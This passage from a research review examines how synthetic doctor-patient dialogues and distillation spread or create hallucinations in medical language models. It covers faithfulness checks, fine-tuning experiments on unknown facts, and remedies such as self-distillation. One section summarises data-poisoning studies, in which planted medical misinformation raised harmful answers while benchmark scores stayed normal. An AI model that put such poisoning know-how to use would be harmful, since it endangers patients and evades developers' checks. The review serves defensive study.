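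### Later pipelines and what their checks miss

Later projects added checks to keep dialogues faithful while the model writes them. *Synthetic Patient-Physician Dialogue Generation from Clinical Notes Using LLM* (Das, Albassam and Sun, 2024) introduced the earliest of these, a crude check in a system called SynDial. SynDial has GPT-3.5 write a dialogue, then scores its word overlap with the note and, where one exists, with a human dialogue. If the score is too low, GPT-3.5 tries again, for up to three rounds in total. The feedback contains only the score and a request to improve it, so it doesn't identify which statement was wrong.

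SynDial's dialogues reached an overlap of 0.52 with the note, on a scale from 0 to 1, while human dialogues scored about 0.35 on the same kind of measure in Wang and colleagues' test. Pushing the overlap higher therefore makes a dialogue less like human conversation and encourages the copying that the practitioners disliked. SynDial also has GPT-3.5 shorten any note over about 4,000 tokens to under 300 before generating the dialogue, which could remove a great deal of clinical detail.

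Das and colleagues report that SynDial beats NoteChat on factuality, by 0.53 to 0.34. But their factuality score is only concept recall against the note, so a dialogue that covered the whole note and added invented diseases would score a perfect 1. NoteChat came last of four systems on this measure, although it had the highest recall in Wang and colleagues' own test. The two teams used different software to find concepts, and Wang and colleagues compared dialogues with human conversations rather than with notes.

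Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025), in *MedSynth*, generated the notes as well as the dialogues. Their 10,035 pairs of notes and dialogues cover 2,001 diagnosis codes. GPT-4o first generates a patient scenario for each code. A judge, also GPT-4o, checks whether the scenario is medically accurate, plausible and different enough from earlier ones, and returns failures with comments. Once a scenario passes, GPT-4o writes the note and then the dialogue. A final step adds small talk and checks that the dialogue includes everything in the note.

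The developers describe this last check as a way to reduce hallucinations, but it looks for information from the note that is missing from the dialogue. A dialogue can include the entire note and still add a drug that isn't in it. Moreover, GPT-4o invented the note, so even a faithful dialogue will repeat any error in the scenario that the judge misses.

The evidence that the judge helps is mixed. The team trained models to write notes from dialogues and dialogues from notes, using data made with and without the judge, and had a panel of language models compare the results. The panel preferred the with-judge version for 57.5% of the notes, but the without-judge version for 55% of the dialogues. Three medical professionals evaluated MedSynth, but they rated notes written by models trained on it and never checked the synthetic dialogues for errors. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues say that their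 pipeline does not guarantee medical correctness.

*EMSDialog* has the strictest check of these projects. Software extracts the concepts from the ambulance record and from the model's plan or dialogue. It pairs concepts with identical wording first, then those with sufficiently similar meanings. Unmatched concepts count as missing if they come from the record and as hallucinated if they come from the plan or dialogue. The model must revise its plan and its first draft until the software finds no missing or hallucinated concepts. A final rewrite for natural speech is limited to five rounds.

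The check is limited by the accuracy of the software that finds the concepts. On 43 records and dialogues that the team annotated by hand, the software found 62.29% of the concepts, and 74.26% of what it found was correct. If the software misses an invented finding, the check can't catch it. In a separate test with planted errors, the checker caught 86% of the added concepts, but that test started from concepts the software had already extracted.

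A second checker, which uses a language model to criticise style, also hallucinated. About 23% of its criticisms were wrong, and 15.8% of the wrong ones cited a rule that did not exist.

### An expert count of unsupported statements

*EMSDialog* also comes closest to counting errors per dialogue. A certified emergency professional reviewed 43 dialogues from each of several methods, one for each diagnosis in the set, and judged whether the ambulance record stated or reasonably implied the medical content of each utterance. The last column below is an estimate that combines those judgments with each method's average dialogue length.

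| Method | Concept precision against the record | Supported utterances | Average utterances per dialogue | Unsupported utterances per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 67.69% | 80.76% | 58 | about 11 |
| NoteChat pipeline, re-run | 80.12% | 95.23% | 182 | about 9 |
| *EMSDialog* | 91.06% | 99.23% | 114 | about 1 |

The NoteChat pipeline produces a far higher share of supported utterances than a single prompt. But its dialogues are three times as long, so training on one would expose a student model to nearly as many unsupported statements. *EMSDialog* does much better on both measures. Fewer than 1% of its utterances counted as unsupported, but about 9% of its medical concepts had no match in the record. These figures differ partly because reasonable inferences passed the utterance check and many utterances contain no medical concept.

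These estimates rest on one reviewer's judgments of a small sample and assume that the reviewed dialogues were of average length. Statements were checked only against the record, so an error written down by the ambulance crew would count as supported, a limitation the developers acknowledge. Still, the result is good evidence that checking a dialogue against its source while writing it can remove most unsupported statements. It doesn't show how training on such dialogues affects a doctor model, because the team used them to train models that predict a diagnosis from a conversation.

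### Grounding the training data in medical definitions

A patient's record can't correct a teacher model's mistakes about medicine itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tried to prevent such mistakes by giving a small model entries from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a standard vocabulary of medical terms, while it wrote training data. The data consists of exam-style questions with explanations, which are similar to synthetic dialogues but not the same.

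SAGE generates two kinds of question. For a question about a single concept, such as chronic pain, the model receives the official definition and an angle to ask about. For a question that links several concepts, it receives the concept names and two example questions, but no definitions. The model then answers each new question three more times, and SAGE keeps the question if its original answer matches the majority answer.

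Li and colleagues acknowledge that this vote can fail because a model with a gap in its knowledge can give the same wrong answer every time. They also tried having the model check its output against the definitions afterwards. Student models trained on that version averaged 64.54% on five medical question sets, compared with 68.12% for the standard version. The team concluded that a small model is too unreliable at detecting subtle contradictions, and that supplying the facts before writing starts works better.

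Ungrounded methods make the errors that SAGE is meant to prevent. One rival method produced a question whose supposedly correct answer attributes sharp pain to C fibres, which carry slow, dull pain. But one of SAGE's showcase examples also contains an error, describing a ganglion cyst as a benign tumour arising from "the ganglia of the tendon sheaths". A ganglion cyst is a fluid-filled swelling that grows from a joint or tendon sheath, and tendon sheaths have no ganglia. The model had written this question without definitions because it was of the kind that links several concepts. The error was not caught in the vote, and Li and colleagues did not have clinicians check the full set.

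Li and colleagues also measured hallucination in the student models, which the dialogue projects above did not. On medical questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the SAGE-trained model hallucinated in 20.60% of cases, compared with 22.61% and 32.66% for models trained on data from two rival methods. A second test asked about fabricated medical matters, where the right response is to recognise that the question makes no sense. The SAGE-trained model failed 89.28% of the time, against 90.84% and 91.59% for the rivals, so grounding the training data in definitions had done almost nothing to teach it when not to answer.

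## Comparisons of fine-tuned models: how errors pass from data to model

Unsupported statements in synthetic dialogues do the most damage if models trained on them learn to make similar statements. Testing for this requires comparing trained models. The strongest method is to fine-tune one copy of a model on flawed examples and another on corrected ones. Measuring a single model before and after training is weaker, because it shows that training changed the error rate but not which property of the data was responsible. Comparing finished medical models with general-purpose ones is the weakest method, because the models differ in much more than their medical training.

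All the experiments described here trained models on material other than doctor-patient dialogues, such as discharge summaries and written reasoning about exam questions. They examine how training text affects the trained model, but how well their results apply to dialogues is a matter of judgment.

### The same summaries with and without unsupported facts

Hegselmann and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of errors in the training data. They started with the 100 doctor-written summaries in which two medical students had marked 286 hallucinations, then made a second version by deleting or replacing every marked passage. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B, a large model from Meta, on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. Both copies took as input the section of the hospital record that describes the patient's stay. Each model then summarised the records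 of 20 new patients. The same students marked the hallucinations in these summaries, which the team had shuffled so that the students couldn't tell which model had written each one.

The team also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning it. Its prompt included five original example summaries, five cleaned ones, or none.

| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
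| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, prompted | none | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The original summaries contained an average of 2.86 hallucinations each, about as many as the summaries written by the Llama model trained on them. Training on cleaned data reduced the model's hallucinations by about two-fifths. The length of its summaries and the number of missing facts barely changed, so the reduction did not come from including less information.

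Some of the remaining 1.55 per summary may come from errors that survived the cleaning. Working separately, the students had agreed on only 1.55 of the 2.86 marks per summary, so they probably both missed a few. Others probably come from Llama itself, but the team didn't test it without fine-tuning, so nobody knows how often it hallucinated before.

GPT-4 does have such a baseline. Five flawed examples raised its rate from 0.45 to 0.70 hallucinations per summary, while five cleaned ones left it nearly unchanged at 0.40. But over 20 summaries these rates amount to 9, 14 and 8 hallucinations, most of them unsupported words such as adjectives. The effect is in the expected direction but too small to rely on.

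Cleaning helped most with invented diagnoses and drug details, which are the errors most likely to hurt a patient. In the Llama summaries, unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7, and unsupported medications, a label that includes doses, fell from 9 to 1. Together they account for 17 of the 21 hallucinations that cleaning removed. Unsupported words hardly changed, from 11 to 10, and statements that contradicted the record rose from 3 to 4.

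One pair of summaries contains almost the same error as this report's running example, in which a woman with diabetes takes metformin. The model trained on the original summaries told the patient to increase her metformin to 1000 mg twice a day, a dose the record didn't support. The model trained on cleaned summaries told her to continue her medications as before. Both models wrongly told her to continue antibiotics at home. Hegselmann and colleagues describe nearly all of these errors as reasonable advice that patient summaries often contain, but that seems too lenient for an instruction to change a dose.

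The main weakness is the small sample of 20 summaries per model. The number of hallucinations varied greatly between patients, with standard deviations of 2.39 and 1.99 for the two Llama models. If the two sets of summaries are treated as independent, a gap this large would occur about 14% of the time even if cleaning had no effect. Both models summarised the same patients, so a patient-by-patient comparison might give a firmer answer, but the published averages don't allow one. A larger experiment that the team cites offers some support. Adams and colleagues (2022) automatically revised 45,000 training examples for medical summaries and also reduced hallucination.

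Doctors, not a language model, wrote the flawed summaries, and most of what the students marked was probably true. The model still learned to add such facts without a source. This result, though from a different kind of text, gives some experimental support to the argument that NoteChat's dialogues could teach a model to state facts from records it hasn't been given.

A hundred examples were enough to produce the effect. This shows that a few flawed examples can change how a large model writes, but also that a team of experts could correct the examples by hand. Repeating the experiment on synthetic dialogues would need about a hundred conversations, their source notes, and a second version of each conversation with the unsupported statements removed.

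### Errors planted on purpose

Data-poisoning studies reverse this design by deliberately adding errors to training data. The best-known medical example is by Alber, Yang and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine*. According to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice on a US government patient-safety site, the researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, producing models that could endanger patients. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8%.

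The 0.001% is a share of the whole dataset, whereas the harmful completions were responses to adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out bad answers. A tiny share of a huge dataset can also be a large share of its text about one drug or vaccine. Dividing one number by the other therefore doesn't show that the model amplified the errors several thousand times. A fair measure of amplification would compare the proportion of false statements about a subject in the training text with the proportion in the model's answers about that subject.

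More important for doctor models, the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. According to the same review, it caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of its flags were correct. But such a filter, like a drug handbook, can't be expected to catch an invented dose of metformin if that dose is ordinary.

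Poisoned fine-tuning is closer to how developers make a doctor model. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that both open-source and proprietary models are vulnerable to it across tasks in disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Accidental errors in synthetic dialogues are probably scattered across many facts, so each gets less reinforcement than a falsehood that an attacker chooses and repeats. But if the teacher model makes the same mistake every time a subject comes up, its dialogues will resemble a poisoned dataset.

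### A cleaner teacher and a less reliable student

Training can also add errors that a model does not inherit from its data. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, studied distillation, which trains a student model on text written by a stronger teacher. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam with chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its final answer. The team kept only the solutions that reached the right answer and trained the student, Qwen3-8B, to imitate them.

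This worked well by the usual measures. The team had the student model answer each of 1,273 test questions 64 times and scored its most common answer. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than before.

The team then split one written solution per question into steps and had an LLM judge, Kimi-K2.6, check each step separately. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the step, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence and consider only whether the medical content was wrong. The error rates exclude steps the judge labeled uncertain.

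The share of the student's steps that contained an error rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% afterwards. The teacher's rate on the same test was 17.3%. The trained student wrote shorter solutions, averaging 7.0 steps instead of 8.8, but the published counts still imply about 3.2 wrong steps per question, up from 2.4.

This fits the definition of amplification, since the student made errors almost three times as often as its teacher, though part of that gap existed before training. The direction of the change is more telling. The student's error rate should have fallen from 30.6% towards the teacher's 17.3% if it had simply taken on the teacher's habits, but it rose by about 20 percentage points. A developer could therefore find that the training text is much more accurate than the student's own writing and still end up with a student that writes more falsehoods than before.

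#### How the answers improved while the reasoning got worse

Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions on which the student's repeated answers had been closely split. After training, its most common answer changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159 improved cases, the correct option had already been its second most common answer. Training shifted the student between answers it was already giving, which takes much less knowledge than correctly explaining why a patient has one disease and not another.

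Selecting solutions with correct answers does not solve the problem. On the 784 questions where the student gave the right answer in the checked solution both before and after training, the share of wrong steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. This is a concern for synthetic training data in general, because a common filter keeps any text that reaches the right final answer, or the answer that most attempts agree on, and such a text can still contain several false statements.

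The student used cautious words such as "may" or "likely" about as often as before, even though far more of its statements were wrong. Within a single solution, hedged steps were still more likely to be wrong than confident ones, but readers couldn't tell from the hedging that the whole solution had become less reliable.

The increase was largest in steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, where the error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. This increase is uncertain because the judge knew the correct answer and may have marked reasonable alternatives as errors. When Jiang and colleagues hid the answer from the judge on a subset of 500 questions, the rate for these steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be due to chance. The increase across all steps persisted in the same test, with the rate rising from 28.8% to 46.2%.

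#### Whether to believe the judge

A 50% error rate is surprising enough, in a model that answers most exam questions correctly, to raise doubts about the judge's reliability. The team therefore repeated the check with two other models as judges, each on 500 questions, and ran one of them again without the instruction to ignore tone. They also had a clinical expert label 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of labelled steps that contained an error.

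| Judge | Student before training | Student after training | Student trained by a weaker teacher | Stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 41.1% | 17.3% |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 15.6% | 6.9% |
| GLM-4-32B, without the tone instruction | 11.6% | 26.0% | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Clinical expert | 27.4% | 40.7% | – | 2.4% |

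Every judge ranked the teacher first, the untrained student second and the trained student last, but their error counts differ widely. GLM and Hunyuan also labelled more than half of the steps uncertain, which makes their results weak evidence. If all of those steps were correct, the increase in errors after training would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM with the tone instruction and to a quarter of a point for Hunyuan.

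The evidence therefore comes mainly from Kimi and the clinician. The clinician found fewer errors than Kimi in all three sets of steps, and almost none in the teacher's steps, so Kimi probably counts too many. But the error rate the clinician found also rose after training, by 13.3 points, about two-thirds of the rise Kimi found. One person's labels on 150 steps aren't enough to establish the size of the effect, but they make it unlikely that the effect is an artifact of Kimi's judging.

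Writing style could still have skewed the judge's ratings, because the original student tended to write numbered lists and the trained one wrote smoother prose. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had Kimi rewrite the original student's steps as prose and the trained student's as outlines, then judge them again. The gap remained, with error rates of 26.1% for the original student and 47.7% for the trained one.

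#### What the weaker teacher shows

The team also trained a copy of the student on solutions by a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. In a separate check, Kimi flagged errors in 31.5% of Qwen3-14B's own steps, nearly twice the stronger teacher's rate. Yet the student trained on its solutions had a lower error rate than the student trained on the stronger teacher's, 41.1% compared with 50.3%. The opposite would be expected if errors passed from teacher to student by copying alone. The weaker teacher's student also improved less in accuracy, reaching 78.8%.

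The other judges' scores don't clearly support that ranking. The gap was less than two points in GLM's scores when it was told to ignore tone, and there was no gap in Hunyuan's. The cautious conclusion is that the more accurate teacher did not produce a student with more accurate reasoning, and whether the student's reasoning was less accurate depends on the judge. Replacing an error-prone teacher with a better one would improve the dialogues but may not be enough to fix a doctor model.

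#### Which students it happens to

The reasoning of three other student models also got worse when they learned from the stronger teacher. On 500 questions, the share of wrong steps rose from 31.5% to 37.9% for Qwen3-14B, from 22.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-32B, and from 31.2% to 45.5% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Mistral-7B was the exception. Its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its share of wrong steps fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Mistral started with so little medical knowledge that the teacher's solutions added to it, while the stronger students mainly picked up an expert's way of writing. The drop in wrong steps is doubtful, however, because the judge labelled 14.9% of the trained Mistral's steps uncertain, compared with 0.1% before training. If those steps were all wrong, there would be no drop.

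The exception may apply to early doctor models. The student model trained on NoteChat dialogues was LLaMA2-7B, which is older and generally weaker than Mistral-7B, so training may have improved its medical statements overall. A developer who fine-tuned a newer model on the same dialogues couldn't assume the same benefit.

The effect also depends on the task. On a second set of medical exam questions, the trained Qwen3-8B was no more accurate than the original (59.4% and 59.6%), but its share of wrong steps rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. On school science questions, where a short explanation follows closely from the answer, the same recipe produced no clear increase in wrong steps (9.2% before and 8.6% after). The damage seems to occur where a short answer leaves many medical claims unchecked. A doctor's turn in a synthetic dialogue often has no answer key, so there is reason to expect the problem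 there too, but this is an extrapolation from exam questions.

### Copying a teacher's particular mistakes

In *HuluOPD*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a student model makes the same mistakes as its teacher, which a comparison of error rates can't show. Their models answer questions about medical images. They combined the skills of five specialist teachers (for ultrasound, pathology, dental images and two kinds of eye image) in one small student, once with HuluMed-4B and once with the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B.

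In the first stage of training, the student learned to imitate answers the teachers had written. In the second, it wrote its own answers to new questions and was trained to match the relevant teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. The team never gave the student the correct answers, so nothing in the process could correct a teacher's mistakes.

Training raised the average question-answering scores of both student models, from 58.3 to 72.9 for HuluMed-4B and from 53.6 to 68.9 for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The teachers averaged 77.7. But on the questions the teachers got wrong, about a fifth of the total, both students were less accurate after training than before.

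The students also moved towards their teachers' particular errors. When student and teacher were both wrong, HuluMed-4B picked the teacher's wrong option in 72% of cases, up from 55% before training, and Qwen3.5-0.8B did so in 65%, up from 44%. Every model is prone to some of the same wrong options, so the earlier figures are needed as a baseline. Part of the increase comes from questions that a student got right before training and wrong afterwards, and these errors still count as inherited from the teacher.

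After training, 64% of HuluMed-4B's errors were on questions that its teacher also got wrong, up from 38%. Multiplying 64% by the 72% suggests that nearly half of the student's errors were identical to the teacher's, up from about a fifth before training. A developer who graded the student against the teacher's answers would mark these identical errors as correct.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the students gained about ten times as much as they lost, and conclude that the students inherited mostly knowledge. That is a fair summary of the final answers, and it is consistent with the results for Qwen3-8B, whose final answers also improved. Zhang and colleagues give one example in which the students' explanations improved along with their answers, but they report no step-by-step count of false statements, so their students could have the same hidden problem.

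Teacher models can mislead student models on general subjects too. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had students write both right and wrong solutions to the same problems. On some tasks, the teacher gave the wrong solution a higher probability than the right one more than half the time. In those cases, a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities would be pushed towards the wrong solution.

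### Medical models against general-purpose ones

If training on medical text spreads errors, medical models might hallucinate more than general ones, and one comparison appears to show this. Kim and colleagues compared seven general-purpose models with four medical ones on seven tasks, using a broad definition of hallucination that includes bad reasoning. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Their test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of one general and one medical model.

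The gap between the general and medical models can't show that medical fine-tuning does harm. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, which gave hallucination-free responses 87.6% of the time without any special prompting, and none of the medical models was fine-tuned from it. To attribute the gap to fine-tuning, one would have to compare each medical model with the general model it came from. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, a review by Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), nonetheless cites the gap as an indication that narrow fine-tuning can make models overfit and confabulate.

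*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) measured hallucination in four models of similar size on medical question sets, and its results show how much the starting model could matter.

| Model | Built on | Release of the starting model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | LLaMA | February 2023 | 57.3% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 | July 2023 | 55.7% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral | September 2023 | 44.6% |
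| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | general model | July 2024 | 20.8% |

As a group, the three medical models hallucinate more than twice as often as the general one. But the rates also fall with each newer starting model, including among the medical models. Size can't explain the pattern, because all four models have seven or eight billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The table has only one general model, so the effect of medical training can't be separated from the effect of the starting model's age.

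The rates also depend heavily on the questions. On the set based on the US licensing exam, PMC-LLaMA's rate was 74.6% and Meditron's 74.2%. If the rate counts wrong answers, which seems likely for multiple-choice questions, this is about what random guessing among four options would give. On a large set of machine-generated questions about research abstracts, every model stayed below 8%. An average over several question sets mixes two different problems, since a model may be guessing on an exam it can't handle or may have learned from its training data to invent facts.

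The same objection applies to Pandit and colleagues' finding that general models can be better than medical ones at detecting hallucinations when they have the source text. Kim and colleagues themselves attribute the gap mainly to the reasoning ability and broad knowledge that large models acquire in pre-training. On that explanation, the medical models lacked these strengths before they were fine-tuned, and the medical data need not have done any damage. The explanation also fits the later results of Warner and colleagues, in which newer medical models generally did better on medical tasks than comparable general ones.

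## Controlled studies of why training causes fabrication

The student model trained on exam explanations wrote more false statements than its teacher, so fine-tuning must also produce errors in ways other than copying. Learning unfamiliar facts may damage a model's memory of familiar ones, or each round of training on machine-written text may lose some of what the human records contained. Researchers have tested both explanations in controlled experiments, but with short factual questions and medical records rather than doctor-patient dialogues.

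### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which simple questions PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already answer correctly, such as where a town is or who founded a company. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They labelled a fact "highly known" if the most likely answer was always right and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. Two categories in between covered facts the model sometimes got right.

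They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and accuracy on the test questions fell as they did so. A simple equation fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, memorising that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. A model trained only on unknown facts until it had memorised them answered 55.8% of highly known questions correctly, down from 95.6% earlier in training.

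Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer over 40% of the test questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 61.8% and did not fall with longer training. The researchers tested only one model and short answers, so it is unclear how well these remedies work for longer text, such as a doctor's turn in a dialogue.

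Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models. They define a hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts outside the training set.

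In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question format and got 93% of the untouched facts right. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the untouched ones fell to 78%. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The drop in accuracy therefore came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points. They lost 18 to 19 points on facts they had known less firmly. Models may also know facts about rare diseases less firmly, since little text discusses them, but the experiment contained no medical questions.

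### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. The first, copied behaviour, is that every training example gives a confident answer, even where the model has no knowledge, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. Any unknown facts should then do similar harm. The second, capacity, is that new facts take up limited storage and push out old ones, so the harm should depend on how many facts the model learns. The third, interference, is that a model stores similar facts in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs similar ones. The harm should then depend on how closely the new facts resemble the old.

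To separate these, the team taught the model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names recombined from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but never by more than 4 with random identifiers, however many facts it learned.

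Partly scrambled names gave results in between. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 for names with two pieces scrambled, 7.2 for names with one piece scrambled, and 10.3 for fully name-like places. The drop was larger when the untrained model's internal representations of the names were more similar to those of real cities.

A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. When a model learns a new fact, the score of each possible answer to an old question shifts by roughly

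shift = learning rate × push towards that answer × overlap between the new subject and the old one

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards "Greece" when someone asks about Milan, because the two names overlap. Training on a random identifier pushes the model just as hard, but the identifier overlaps with very little else. Kaplan and colleagues use this formula to predict which facts will degrade most, but not by how much.

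The result is strong evidence against the capacity account. It is weaker evidence against copied behaviour, because the model could have learned to guess only when a question names something that looks like a real place. Gekhman and colleagues' results are also consistent with copied behaviour. In their experiment the harm spread, though less strongly, to kinds of question absent from training, which they attribute to a learned habit of answering without knowledge. Their "I don't know" remedy doesn't show whether copied behaviour is the cause, because it removes both the new facts and the example of guessing.

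### From invented places to invented patients

The experiment that most resembles learning patient details used invented people. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made up 3,000 individuals, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a small Qwen model 2,000 of the biographies and kept the other 1,000 unknown to it. They then trained the model to answer questions about half of the people it knew and tested it on the other half.

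When the practice questions about one attribute used only unknown people, average accuracy on that attribute fell from 54.0% to 24.9%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about three points. Training lasted only three passes through the data, so stopping early may offer less protection than Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest. However, Dang and colleagues replaced questions about known people with questions about unknown ones, so part of the fall may come from losing practice on known people.

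Keeping some known people in the practice questions for the attribute reduced the harm considerably. A small set of entirely unknown facts did more damage than a larger set that mixed known and unknown facts. A doctor model's training set could have this weakness if, for example, every previous test result mentioned in its dialogues was invented.

Dang and colleagues also measured attention, which is how a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding question. When they penalised changes in attention during training, the model kept more of its accuracy on the affected attribute, which suggests that the shift contributes to the errors.

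Errors spread to other tasks mainly through similar wording. Scores fell by 25.6 points on a reasoning task that the model had been trained on with unknown people, by 16.6 on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Synthetic dialogues written from one prompt often share phrases, which could help errors spread from one clinical subject to another.

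Details about synthetic patients are usually unknown facts for the base model, which cannot have learned a dose or admission date that the teacher invented or took from a private note. Published case reports, which NoteChat also uses, are a partial exception because they may have been in the pre-training data. As in the argument about missing notes, the risky details are those that only the doctor supplies.

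Applying these experiments to doctor models is an inference. The experiments measured whether models forgot general facts, whereas the metformin example concerns an invented detail about a new patient. The nearest equivalent would be a model that memorises thousands of invented doses and then becomes less reliable about the usual dose of metformin. A dose mentioned in a long conversation may also be harder to memorise than the answer to a short question. But interference was worst when the training data overlapped heavily with what the model knew, and synthetic patients probably do overlap heavily, because they have ordinary names and take real drugs.

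### Protecting what the model already knows

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as its own teacher. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training on known and unknown facts together with an extra penalty:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_distill(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets how much that counts. The team set λ to 1. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each token position is

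KL = Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows when the new model gives little probability to tokens that were likely under the old one. Kaplan and colleagues also sharpen both sets of probabilities before comparing them. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the sum penalizes changes to its other predictions.

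A simpler alternative is to train only the attention layers, which move information between words, and not the feed-forward layers, which store much of the model's factual knowledge. A model trained this way learned the question format but almost none of the new facts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Untouched known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
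| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the fall from the 93% peak to about 2 points while the model learned nearly as many new facts. This is a weakness for a doctor model, because self-distillation should also let it learn any false medical statements in the training dialogues. Training only the attention layers looks better suited to synthetic dialogues, because developers want the model to learn how a doctor talks and not the details of imaginary patients. But in the larger models, training all the attention parameters did not prevent the forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single component of the attention layers.

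They also tested both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the general instruction set that ChatDoctor's developers used before their medical training. After five passes, factual accuracy had fallen from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. But accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was only 2.6 points, or six questions out of 229, below that of the untrained model. Realistic training data may therefore do much less harm than the main experiment suggests.

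Dang and colleagues found a simpler remedy in putting known facts at the end of training. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained entirely on known facts. Training on the same mixture in random order produced lower accuracy. A developer could try this by ending training with dialogues about well-established medicine, though neither team tested whether its remedies stop a model from inventing details about a patient.

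### Repeated training on AI-written records

Machine-written training text can also harm a model by leaving things out. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real medical records, had it write artificial ones, and trained the next model on those alone. They repeated this for four generations. Each new model started from the original base model, so any damage could pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

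In one experiment, He and colleagues used 790 clinical notes and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The real notes contained 656 different medical terms, while four successive generations of artificial notes contained 464, 379, 303 and 222. The largest loss came in the first generation, which matters most for doctor models because many of them learn from text only one step removed from human records. But modern teacher models have far larger vocabularies than GPT-2, and the experiment used text-generation settings that favour likely words, which makes rare terms rarer with each generation.

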